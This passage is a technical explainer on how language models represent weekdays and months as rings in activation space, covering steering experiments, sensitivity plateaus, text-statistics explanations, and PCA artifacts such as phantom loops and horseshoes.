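| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

When Wurgaft and colleagues steered along the curve, probability moved through the days in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. When they steered in a straight line, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes words that aren't days became more likely than any single day. This is good evidence that steering along the curve is the better way to control the model's answer. The size of the advantage is less certain, because steering along the curve changed only the 64 components, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation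 with an average.

The correlations say little about the points between the days. They do include extra points, four on the path between each pair of weekdays, but these come from the two splines, not from running the model on in-between activations. If both curves pass through seven evenly spaced days in the same order, the correlation will be perfect whatever the model does with the space between them. (The real spacing is somewhat uneven. *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes weekend days that sit apart from the midweek ones in activation space.)

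The deviation score has a similar limitation. If the output stayed on Monday for half of the path and then flipped to Tuesday, the score would still be low, because both days lie on the behaviour manifold and the output would be close to it almost the whole time. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that recover concepts from activations, also samples points along a spline and checks whether each one produces a valid instance of the concept. For weekdays, a midpoint that produced either Monday or Tuesday would pass. The evidence for gradual change in the steering experiment is therefore the plotted probabilities, which shift smoothly from one day to the next.

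Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a path along the behaviour manifold and searching for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The paths they found followed the activation manifold more closely than the straight line did, with an *R*² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.75 against 0.32 for months. The search could have found different activations that gave the same outputs, so this result supports the curve. But a target path from Thursday to Sunday passes through Friday and Saturday, and we would expect the activations to pass near the centroids for those days, so the match is weaker evidence about the curve between centroids.

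None of this requires the midpoints to have their own meaning. Goodfire's plain-language account of the work, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, describes the data as seven clusters in a rough circle and the curve as a model of their arrangement.

### Steering near the input

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, fitted the same kind of spline at the position of the day's name in layer 2. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" instead of questions, because a question about weekdays forces the model to answer with one of seven words. The seven day names made up 74% of the next-word probability at the end of the questions, but only 2% at the end of the sentences.

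They steered by subtracting the centroid of the day in the sentence and adding a point on the spline, which left everything else about the sentence unchanged. They moved around the ring in equal steps and measured the effect at the full stop, on the output and on the layer 28 activation. A step changed little near each day but a lot between days. This contrast grew from layer to layer, so it doesn't arise only in the final conversion to words.

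They also measured sensitivity at single points, using the Jacobian. Write *x* for the activation at layer 2 and *y* for the activation at layer 28. The Jacobian is the matrix *J* with entries

$$J_{ij}=\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}$$

A small change δ to *x* changes *y* by about *J*δ. If δ has length one, the length of *J*δ is the sensitivity in that direction. The Frobenius norm of *J*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, combines the sensitivities in every direction into one number.

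Gupta and colleagues calculated this norm at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre, up to 1.6 times the radius of the ring. In Llama, they found seven regions of low sensitivity, each centred on a weekday and stretching inwards and outwards along the radius like a spoke. The next table shows how many times more sensitive the model is between the days than at them, for points on the ring.

| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
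|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction outside the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The argument that low sensitivity indicates discrete states rests on earlier work about activation plateaus. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) report that when a researcher moves an activation from one input's value to another's, the later layers often barely respond for most of the way but change suddenly somewhere in the middle. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that these flat regions are absent in untrained models and that their boundaries sharpen with training and model size. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*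 (2024) reports that artificial activations built from an SAE's dictionary vectors lack the plateaus that surround real ones. Low sensitivity therefore suggests that an activation is of a kind the model normally produces. On this reading, the model normally produces activations at the seven weekdays but not along the arcs between them.

The table supports some parts of this argument better than others. The contrast along the ring is large in Llama and Mistral, but any boundary between "Monday" and "Tuesday" would make the model sensitive to movement across it, even without plateaus. A plateau should also be flatter in directions unrelated to the ring, and there the contrast is only 9% in Llama and absent in GPT-2 XL. This weak contrast keeps the Frobenius norm nearly flat, because in Llama the norm combines more than 4,000 perpendicular directions, only two of which lie in the ring's plane.

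Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet know what causes plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. They also checked whether the seven steps come from the names of the days, whose scores change a lot as the activation moves around the ring. When they excluded 14 weekday tokens from the output, the overall signal became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. Random sets of other tokens showed the same pattern. The day names therefore account for much of the effect but not all of it.

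### Time, doubt and ordinary text

A more direct approach is to look for inputs whose activations fall between the days. Gupta and colleagues first tried the time of day, using sentences that give a clock time and then a weekday. The hour had its own direction, at 88 degrees to the plane of the ring, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside that plane.

The small remaining effect moved each day in the direction Engels and colleagues had reported, but by at most 6.3 degrees. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, so if the ring ran continuously from midnight to midnight, with noon at each day's centroid, a time just before midnight should be about 25 degrees from the centroid. The shift is real, but it may have nothing to do with time, because phrases about the weather and mood, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

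The researchers strengthened the case with an intervention. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the weekday's activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day, at each layer from 2 to 28. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of equal size along the "late–early" direction outside the ring made it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The method can evidently change the predicted time, so its tiny effect along the ring is informative. This is probably the best evidence in the paper, because it doesn't depend on any theory of plateaus.

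The midpoints might instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. To test this, Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with different pairs of days and five levels of confidence. They read the activations at the full stop, again at layer 28. As the prompts became less certain, the activations moved inwards along the spoke of one of the two days. Their average distance from the centre fell by 21% to 27%, while their angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. When the prompt favoured the other day, most activations lined up with that day's spoke instead.

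This result rules out less than it seems to. Tuesday is halfway along the ring from Monday to Wednesday, so a model that expressed "Monday or Wednesday" by moving along the ring would confuse it with Tuesday. Unsurprisingly, Llama doesn't do this. Neighbouring days are a more interesting case because no other day lies between them on the ring, but the researchers say that the two spokes are too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly.

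Still, Wurgaft and colleagues found a compatible result in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to add as many as 20 days, and it was less certain of the answer when the number was larger. When they grouped the questions by number, the activations formed a series of separate rings. In both studies, a change in certainty moved activations off the ring rather than around it.

Finally, Gupta and colleagues looked at ordinary web text, in case the arcs encode something nobody had thought to test. They collected 16-token excerpts ending in a weekday, used some to find the plane of the ring, and analysed the remaining 32,799. At first sight, the activations seemed to fill the plane. The typical scatter within a day was 0.65 of the ring's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart.

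Most of this scatter came from the preceding text. For each excerpt, the researchers replaced the last word with each of the other six days, then subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius, and the points formed seven separate clusters. The subtraction removes any shift that the context applies to all seven days alike, but it would not hide a movement around the ring, because turning all seven points by the same angle leaves their average unchanged.

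The test uses excerpts that stop at the weekday, so it misses every case where the time comes after the day, as in "Monday night", which is the usual order in English. Llama processes text from left to right, so its activation at "Monday" can't reflect later words. The ring also seems unlikely to capture these cases at later positions, because it shrinks to about a tenth of its size after the weekday.

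### Why one ring is smooth and the other has steps

Gupta and colleagues attribute the disagreement about steering mainly to which layer is steered. To check that the prompts weren't responsible, they repeated the experiment with Wurgaft and colleagues' questions. The answers still changed in steps when they steered the day's name at layer 2, and smoothly when they steered the answer position at layer 28.

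Near the output, some smoothness is almost unavoidable. Suppose Monday's score is 3 points higher than Tuesday's at Monday's centroid and 3 points lower at Tuesday's, and the gap changes steadily in between. Considering only these two days, the probability of Monday is 95% at Monday's centroid, 82% a quarter of the way to Tuesday's, 50% at the midpoint and 5% at Tuesday's centroid. The formula that turns scores into probabilities produces this gradual change whether or not the midpoint means anything. Layer 28 isn't quite that close to the output, but only a few layers come after it.

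An activation steered at layer 2 passes through more than 25 layers before it affects the output. Those layers can shrink small differences near a weekday and enlarge differences between weekdays. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) makes its changes at layer 2 because plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the change from the measurement.

The two studies also steered at different positions, and so they moved different information. The ring carries the day in the question at the name of the day, and the answer at the answer position. On the question prompts, steering at the name succeeded about 70% of the time up to layer 14 but had stopped working by layer 22. Steering at the answer position failed every time until layer 18 and reached 83% success by layer 31. This agrees with Feucht and colleagues' finding that the calculation takes place around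 layer 18. Because the layers where the two interventions work hardly overlap, the experiments can't separate the effect of the layer from that of the position.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Moving the answer's activation along the curve produces a gradual mixture of neighbouring answers, as Wurgaft and colleagues claim, while moving the named day's activation at layer 2 mostly produces one day or another. Neither study reports whether the model's activations ever fall between two answers without intervention. Someone could check by collecting questions on which Llama splits its probability between neighbouring days, and seeing whether its activations at the answer position fall on the arc. The prompts about doubtful flights don't settle this, because they are statements, and the model isn't about to name a day at the full stop.

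Gupta and colleagues thank Joshua Engels, Eric Michaud and Thomas Fel for comments on their draft, so researchers from both earlier studies have seen the argument. There seems to be no published reply yet.

### A quantity with no gaps

Weekdays are a hard case for continuity, because text names them with exactly seven words. At layer 2, the activation at a day's name probably still depends mostly on the word itself, so we would expect seven groups there regardless of how the model uses them later. The groups can still form a ring, which Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show can arise from the statistics of text. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a concept with seven values is especially likely to look discrete, and they suggest colour as a next test.

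Colour has intermediate values that everyone can agree on. Bhalla and colleagues found that a language model's activations for colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as a second dimension. A researcher could describe shades between red and yellow without naming them, for example with numerical colour codes, and check whether the resulting activations fall on the surface between those for red and yellow. Steering from red to yellow at an early layer should then pass through reddish orange, orange and yellowish orange.

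Such a comparison matters most for the sensitivity measure. Janiak and colleagues found flat regions and sharp boundaries when they moved between the activations of quite different prompts after the first layer, so a step between Monday and Tuesday at layer 2 might be typical of early interventions. If sensitivity were even across all hues, the seven steps would be much stronger evidence that weekdays are discrete. If it dipped at "red", "orange" and "yellow", the measure might only be detecting common words. The character count from the line-break task would be another good comparison, because it varies in small steps and no word in the text names it.

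Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car rolls up and down a hill. When they steered its activations along a curve fitted to the car's position, the predicted car moved smoothly up the hill. When they steered in a straight line instead, the car became blurred or ambiguous, then jumped to its destination. The car's intermediate positions are real and the training data included them, so the curve between two positions is much better supported than the arc between two weekdays. But the network is far simpler than a language model and learned only this task.

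In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. The model gradually learned the average and the spread, and predicted further numbers to match. As the researchers varied the average from 300 to 700, the activations traced a smooth, curved path. They trained a linear probe for each of several averages, and could approximate the probe for 350 by interpolating between those for 300 and 400. We wouldn't expect this from unrelated categories such as cats and horses. Steering along the path also kept the spread of the predictions closer to its correct value than steering in a straight line did. But these interventions were at the last layer, so the same objection applies to them as to the ones at layer 28.

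The closest result for colour comes from a model that takes images as well as text. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) made a sequence of 11 images in which an object changes from yellow through orange to red, and other sequences in which a line grows into a square or a standing figure tips over until it is lying down. In each case, the activations that the image-processing part of the model passes to the language part moved gradually from one concept to the other. The researchers call this consistent with continuity, and point out that training could instead have collapsed the images into the separate categories of language. They measured this before the language layers and did not steer along the sequences, so the language layers could still turn a gradual change of colour into a few abrupt ones.

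## How data statistics and projections draw circles

GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a ring, but it does no better than chance at calendar arithmetic. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ring is present by layer 2, although the model doesn't do the arithmetic until around layer 18. Both facts would make sense if the ring came from how people write about days rather than from the network's calculations with them. Linear algebra shows that patterns in the text could easily produce such a ring.

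### From similarity to a ring

Take the dot product of two days' activations as a measure of their similarity. Suppose it is 1 for a day with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring days, 0.25 for days two apart and 0.125 for days three apart. The week wraps around, so Sunday and Monday are neighbours, and no two days are more than three apart. With the days in order from Monday to Sunday, the similarities form this matrix:

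$$\begin{pmatrix}
1 & .5 & .25 & .125 & .125 & .25 & .5\\
.5 & 1 & .5 & .25 & .125 & .125 & .25\\
.25 & .5 & 1 & .5 & .25 & .125 & .125\\
.125 & .25 & .5 & 1 & .5 & .25 & .125\\
.125 & .125 & .25 & .5 & 1 & .5 & .25\\
.25 & .125 & .125 & .25 & .5 & 1 & .5\\
.5 & .25 & .125 & .125 & .25 & .5 & 1
\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front.

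PCA can work from this matrix without the activations. It finds the matrix's eigenvectors, which here are lists of seven numbers that the matrix multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector gives the relative positions of the seven days along one principal component, and its eigenvalue is proportional to the variance along that component.

The eigenvectors of this matrix are cosine and sine waves. To see why, number the days from 0 to 6, write *s*(*d*) for the similarity of two days that are *d* steps apart, and multiply the matrix by the wave cos(2π*kj*/7). For day *i*, the result is

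$$\sum_{d=-3}^{3} s(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k(i+d)}{7}=\cos\frac{2\pi ki}{7}\sum_d s(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{7}-\sin\frac{2\pi ki}{7}\sum_d s(d)\sin\frac{2\pi kd}{7}$$

The last sum is zero, because a step forwards and a step backwards have the same similarity but sines of opposite sign. What remains is the original wave multiplied by

$$\lambda_k=\sum_d s(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{7}$$

which is the same for every day. The sine wave of frequency *k* has the same eigenvalue, so the two waves come as a pair with equal variance. Plotted against each other, they place the seven days evenly around a circle.

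| Frequency *k* | Eigenvalue | Share of variance after centring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 2.75 | Removed |
| 1 | 1.29, twice | 60.6% |
| 2 | 0.48, twice | 22.7% |
| 3 | 0.36, twice | 16.7% |

The constant wave is the part that all seven days share, and PCA removes it by subtracting their average. The first two principal components are then the cosine and sine of frequency 1, which arrange the days in calendar order and account for about 61% of the remaining variance.

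The slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue here because similarity falls with distance. If days three apart were the most alike, a faster wave would have the largest eigenvalue, and the order round the ring would look jumbled. If all pairs of days were equally alike, the three pairs of waves would have equal eigenvalues, and PCA's choice of plane would be arbitrary. A ring in calendar order therefore shows that the activations for neighbouring days are more alike than those for distant ones.

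Such a ring of weekdays is also symmetric. Moving every day forward by one leaves all the dot products between their activations unchanged, so a single fixed matrix that preserves lengths and angles carries each day's activation to the next. A researcher who tested for such a matrix would find one even if the network had never done any addition with days.

### Months in Wikipedia

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary text supplies the necessary similarities. They start with word embeddings, an older and much simpler kind of language model that gives each word one fixed vector. These vectors depend only on how often each pair of words occurs close together. The model has no layers and cannot do calendar arithmetic.

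Write *P*ᵢ for the frequency of word *i*, and *P*ᵢⱼ for the frequency with which words *i* and *j* occur near each other. If the words were unrelated, *P*ᵢⱼ would equal *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ. Karkada and colleagues measure the departure from this with

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

which is 0 for unrelated words and 1 for words that occur together three times as often as chance. Earlier work had shown that word embeddings approximately reproduce the largest eigenvectors of this matrix. If the part of the matrix for the months is circulant, the embeddings should form a ring.

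They calculated the matrix for the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia, using about 2.7 billion words of text. For the months, the entries depended mainly on the interval between the two months and very little on where in the year they fell. As the interval grew, the values followed an exponential decay that wraps around the year. The diagonal entries, which pair each month with itself, did not fit this pattern, but they don't affect the shape, because adding the same number to every diagonal entry raises all the eigenvalues equally and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

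From the fitted decay, Karkada and colleagues derived the whole curve, including the faster waves. With the length of the decay written as σ, the wave that repeats *n* times a year should have an amplitude proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

The amplitude falls as *n* rises, so a two-dimensional plot shows a circle. Adding a third component bends the circle into a saddle, like a Pringles crisp. The word embeddings have these shapes. The 365 calendar dates also follow the predicted curves when each date is treated as a single word. The theory gets the frequencies and relative amplitudes approximately right, but usually not the overall scale.

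A local irregularity in the data statistics can distort the shape at that point. "May" is out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when they fitted the principal components. In Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, "May" was out of place when the prompt was only the month's name, but the distortion faded through the layers when the prompt began "The month of the year is". Historical years follow an open curve with kinks at the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has an unusual number of articles.

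Karkada and colleagues also tested whether the ring depends on texts that mention two months together. They set every month–month entry of the matrix to zero, as though the months occurred together exactly as often as expected by chance, and left all the other entries alone. This is a narrower change than removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, which is how the paper's abstract describes the experiment. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a ring in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the original values of the erased entries.

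The information survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Two winter months therefore get similar vectors because they occur near the same words, even if they never occur near each other. In Karkada and colleagues' mathematical model, every seasonal word is most strongly associated with one time of year, and the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of such words. Erasing the 144 entries for co-occurrences between months changes these waves little, because thousands of other entries contribute to them.

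To check this, they built a small matrix from the 12 months and 10 seasonal words, again with the month–month entries erased, and recovered the circle. The numbers "one" to "seventeen" did not work in place of the seasonal words. This comparison somewhat favours the seasonal words, because the researchers selected them by how strongly their relation to the months followed a yearly wave. But adding more words drawn at random from the vocabulary also reduced the error, though more slowly.

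This is strong evidence that text statistics are enough to produce a ring of months, but weaker evidence that they cause the ring in a large language model. The proofs cover word embeddings, and for Gemma, the paper shows only that the activations have the predicted shapes. Karkada and colleagues did not train a language model on altered text to see whether the ring disappeared.

We also can't tell from a ring's origin whether a model uses it. A network can get the arrangement from its training text and then learn to read or rotate it, and Karkada and colleagues expect that language models do use such shapes.

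### A ring that helps with compression

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From data statistics to feature geometry* that interference between features can be useful when the features are correlated. Networks often store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so each active feature slightly disturbs the readings of others. Researchers usually view this interference as noise that a network should keep small and filter out.

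They turned passages of Wikipedia into lists of 10,000 yes-or-no entries, one for each common word, and trained a network to squeeze each list into fewer numbers and rebuild it. If **w**ᵢ is the direction for word *i*, *f*ᵢ is 1 when the word is present and *b*ᵢ is a learned constant, the rebuilt value is

$$\hat f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert\mathbf w_i\rVert^2 f_i+\sum_{j\ne i}(\mathbf w_i\cdot\mathbf w_j)\,f_j+b_i\Big)$$

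Interference is the sum of what the other words in a passage contribute to a word's rebuilt value. Given "Christmas" with no other words, a trained network rebuilt the entry at only about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the passages that contained "Christmas", the surrounding words brought the value closer to 1. "December" helps because its direction is close to that of "Christmas". When all the months are present, as in a list of dates, their contributions almost cancel.

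The months formed a circle in a network that compressed the 10,000 entries to 1,000 numbers. They also formed one when Prieto and colleagues applied PCA directly to the 12 columns of raw data, without a network. Patterns of co-occurrence were enough to produce the circle, since January appears in passages with February and December more often than with August. The days of the week formed a circle in the same way on a collection of web pages.

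In this setting, whether the ring appears depends on how much the network compresses the features. With 12 artificial features whose correlations ran in a cycle, the network kept the circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it placed the features in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With 12 dimensions, it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction, so the circle disappeared. On the Wikipedia data, the months also lost their ring as the network grew, before the Roman numerals lost their order.

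The two theories differ on the effect of adding dimensions. Word embeddings have to reproduce the similarities between words, so on Karkada and colleagues' account the ring remains however many dimensions there are. Prieto and colleagues' network only has to reproduce its input, and with enough dimensions it can do so without representing any relation between the months. A language model has to predict the next word, and the similarity of December and January is often useful for that, so Karkada and colleagues' account may fit language models better. Nobody seems to have tested this by varying the size of a language model and checking whether the ring remains.

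### Telling inherited rings from learned ones

Circles also appear in networks trained on modular addition, where text statistics can't be the cause. To cover both cases, Prieto and colleagues propose distinguishing presence-coding features from value-coding features. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "January", and any geometry among such features comes from correlations and limited room to represent them. A value-coding feature records a number, such as a coordinate or the cosine of an angle, and plotting two of these numbers together produces a circle.

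One suggested test for whether a shape comes from the data's statistics or from the task is whether it matches the pattern of features that occur together in the data, as the ring of months does. In modular addition, each pair of numbers appears only once across the training and test data, so no number is correlated with another, and the circle must come from the task.

A second example used the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States. A small network received two cities and had to give the compass direction from one to the other, such as north-west. The pairs again carried no correlations, but linear probes could read each city's coordinates from its vector, with an *R*² of 0.98 on cities the probes had not seen. The researchers then either kept only the vector directions that carried the values or removed only those directions.

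| Accuracy | City directions | Addition modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged network | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value directions kept | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Value directions removed | 22.4% | 3.1% |

If the inputs are uncorrelated and a circle still appears, the proposed test shows that input statistics did not produce it. But when the correlations match the circle, the test is inconclusive, because the network may still compute with it. Calendar words in real text have matching correlations, and some of the training text also requires counting days, so the test can't classify the rings in Llama or Mistral. Prieto and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

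Their definitions don't separate the cases either. A value-coding feature is any number that a linear readout can recover. If the 12 months have linearly independent activations, a readout can recover any 12 numbers assigned to them, including cosines and sines. Testing the readout on unseen cities avoids this problem, but there are no unseen months, so the ablations are more informative than the definitions for the calendar. A better test would be to train a model on text in which the calendar words had no seasonal or weekly correlations but calendar sums still had correct answers. Any ring it formed would have to come from the sums.

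### How shifted signals make a loop

The rings of months and days are already present in the full space, where the distances between months follow the cycle, and PCA only makes them visible. In other cases, the shape of a PCA plot suggests a second quantity, or a rotation, that the system doesn't have.

Neuroscience has a well-understood example. In *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas*, Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2014) studied 832 neurons from two monkeys that compared vibrations on a fingertip and reported which was faster. They used a variant of PCA that separates activity related to the stimulus from activity related to the decision. This method gave several decision components that looked like derivatives of one another, meaning that one followed the rate of change of another. Kobak and colleagues thought small differences in the neurons'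 timing were the likely cause.

*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) sets out the mechanism with a simple example. Suppose every neuron carries the same signal *z*(*t*), a bump that rises and falls once, and neuron *i* carries it with strength *a*ᵢ. The population's activity then moves back and forth along a single line. But researchers often record the neurons in different sessions and combine them afterwards, and an animal does not respond at exactly the same moment each time. Neuron *i* therefore has a small time shift τᵢ, and its activity is approximately

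$$y_i(t)=a_i\,z(t+\tau_i)\approx a_i\,z(t)+a_i\tau_i\,z'(t)$$

where *z*′ is the rate of change of *z*. The combined activity now has two directions. One has entries *a*ᵢ and follows the signal, and the other has entries *a*ᵢτᵢ and follows its rate of change.

PCA finds these two directions if they are perpendicular and their signals, *z* and *z*′, are uncorrelated. The directions are perpendicular when the average of the shifts, weighted by *a*ᵢ², is zero. The signals are uncorrelated because their product *zz*′ is the derivative of *z*²/2, so it integrates to zero over a bump that starts and ends at zero.

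Plotting the second component against the first gives a closed loop that the population goes round once, although each neuron's activity only rises and falls. Before the bump, both components are zero. As the signal rises, its rate of change is positive, and the point moves out on one side of the first component's axis. At the peak, the rate of change is zero, so the point crosses that axis. As the signal falls, the rate of change is negative, and the point returns to the origin on the other side.

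For a bell-shaped bump with standard deviation *w*, the second direction carries var(τ)/(2*w*²) times as much energy as the first. Shifts of 30% of *w* give only 4.5%, but a plot that scales each axis to fit its data will still show a full, round loop. With larger shifts, the next term of the approximation also matters and adds a component that follows the second derivative, as Kobak and colleagues saw.

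The loop is an artifact only because the shifts come from combining sessions. If the same neurons always responded earlier than others, the activity really would go round a loop on each trial. PCA gives the same plot in both cases, but recording the neurons at the same time would distinguish them.

Shinn (2023), in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, showed that this kind of result is common. Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* that PCA produces oscillating components even when the data contain no oscillations, as long as the signals are smooth in time or space or are shifted copies of each other. PCA also produces wave-like components from photographs, because neighbouring points in an image usually have similar brightness.

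Activations in an artificial network don't come from separate recording sessions, so a difference between two neurons is a real property of the network. But neurons or features often respond to shifted ranges of one quantity, as the features for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku do. PCA will describe these responses with several waves, even though they track only one quantity. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the ripples in curves like the one for character counts are the faster waves that their theory predicts. If so, the ripples could arise without serving any purpose, even though the model uses the curve.

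### Horseshoes from an ordinary line

A line can also look like part of a circle. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, studied votes in the United States House of Representatives in 2005. For the 401 members who had voted often enough, they measured the distance *d* between two members as roughly the share of 669 votes on which the pair disagreed. To limit the effect of noise in large distances, they replaced *d* with 1 − e^(−*d*), which levels off as *d* grows. They then used multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that positions points to reproduce a table of distances. The plot showed two clean horseshoes, one for each party.

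Diaconis and colleagues explain each horseshoe with a model in which the members of a party stand at equal intervals along a line from left to right. If *x* is a member's position from 0 to 1, the first two components are approximately

$$\sin\big(3.67\,(x-\tfrac12)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\big(6.39\,(x-\tfrac12)\big)$$

The first component mostly rises from one end of the line to the other. The second is low at both ends and high in the middle. Plotting one against the other turns the line into a horseshoe whose ends curl slightly inwards.

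In the model, the vertical axis is only a function of the first political dimension, not a second dimension on which moderates differ from extremists of both kinds. With exact distances, the method would have returned the straight line. The order along the horseshoe is still meaningful, and it mostly agreed with independent ratings of how liberal the members were. The effect also doesn't depend on the particular waves. In matrices of this type, the first eigenvector can always run steadily upwards while the second rises and then falls, so plotting the two gives a horseshoe.

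Random movement can produce the same kind of curve. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) studies a point that takes independent random steps in a high-dimensional space. Any two steps are almost perpendicular, so the squared distance between two positions grows in proportion to the number of steps between them. In a long walk of length *T*, the position along principal component *k* at step *t* follows cos(π*kt*/*T*), with a variance proportional to 1/*k*². The first three components therefore account for about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. Plotting the second component against the first gives a smooth U, and other pairs give looping Lissajous curves. A plot of a network's weights along their principal components during training would therefore show smooth curves even if the weights moved at random.

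The weekday example shows how close a line can come to a ring. If similarity still halves with each step but the week runs from Monday to Sunday without wrapping around, Sunday and Monday are six steps apart and become the least similar pair.

| | Week that wraps around | Week with two ends |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Sunday and Monday | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| Two largest eigenvalues after centring | 1.29 and 1.29 | 1.61 and 1.05 |
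| Variance in the plotted plane | 61% | 58% |
| Angle between successive days | 51° | 24° to 57° |
| Angle from Sunday to Monday | 51° | 100° |

Both plots show the seven days in calendar order around the centre, and their planes capture almost the same share of the variance. The calendar order alone therefore can't show that the days form a cycle. The plots differ in the step from Sunday to Monday and in their two eigenvalues. If the days form a cycle, that step should look like the other six and the eigenvalues should be nearly equal. Measuring the distance between Sunday and Monday in the full activation space avoids relying on the projection.

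By this standard, the ring of weekdays in Llama is a real cycle. Gupta and colleagues found that neighbouring days are all 44 to 60 degrees apart, with no wide gap at the end of the week. The ring of 20th-century years that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 is more likely to be a horseshoe, since Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts an open curve for years. Comparing the activations for 1900 and 1999 would show whether the two years are close together in GPT-2 or only look close in the plot.

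## How easily a few points fit a circle or a rotation

Even with no gap at the end of the week, a ring of weekdays is fitted to only seven averages, and many shapes fit seven points. A good fit means little unless the same method would have failed on days in the wrong order. We can work out how often it would fail with counting and linear algebra. The calculations below about chance, probes and rotations do not come from any of the studies, and they treat each day or month as a single centroid.

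### Calendar order by luck

If a network's activations had nothing to do with the calendar, all 360 possible orders of the seven days of the week around a ring would be equally likely. Any one plane would then show calendar order with probability 1/360, or about 0.3%. The chance that at least one plane shows it is about 2.7% for ten independent planes, 24% for a hundred, and 50% for 250.

Researchers can easily look at enough plots to find calendar order by chance. The centroids for the seven days have six principal components, which make 15 pairs, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so there are 480 possible plots. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the plots are not independent, but on average 1.3 of them would still show calendar order by chance. Seven more orders differ from the calendar only by a swap of two neighbouring days. Someone who also accepts those will see a ring in one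 random plane out of 45 on average, and in at least one of ten random planes about 20% of the time.

Months are very unlikely to fall in calendar order around a circle by chance. Twelve points have 19,958,400 possible orders around a circle. Their eleven components make 55 pairs, or 1,760 plots over 32 layers, so the chance that any of these plots shows the exact calendar order is below 1 in 11,000. A ring of months in that order is therefore very good evidence that the activations reflect the calendar in some way. It doesn't show in which way, because correlations in ordinary text are enough to produce the same order.

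For the days of the week, the simplest protection against a chance fit is to choose the plane before looking at the labels. Using the first two principal components at a layer fixed in advance gives only one plot, so the 1/360 figure applies.

### A probe that cannot miss

Seven points, one for each day of the week, span six dimensions unless they happen to lie in a smaller space, just as three points usually span a plane. A linear probe with an offset computes each output coordinate as a weighted sum of those six dimensions plus a constant. It therefore has seven adjustable numbers per coordinate, as many as there are days, and can place each day exactly where the researcher chooses. For example, it could fit the days without error to a regular heptagon in alphabetical order, from Friday and Monday round to Wednesday.

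Keeping only five principal components leaves six adjustable numbers per coordinate for seven days. The fit is then usually imperfect, but still very good. Averaged over every way of assigning the labels, a probe that uses *k* components of *n* centroids explains this share of the variance in the target circle:

$$\frac{k}{n-1}$$

After we subtract their average, the target positions can vary in *n* − 1 independent directions. The components span *k* of these directions, and shuffling the labels spreads the target evenly over all *n* − 1.

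| Values | Components | Average fit with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2 | 33% |
| 7 days | 5 | 83% |
| 7 days | 6 | 100% |
| 12 months | 5 | 45% |
| 12 months | 11 | 100% |
| 150 character counts | 6 | 4% |

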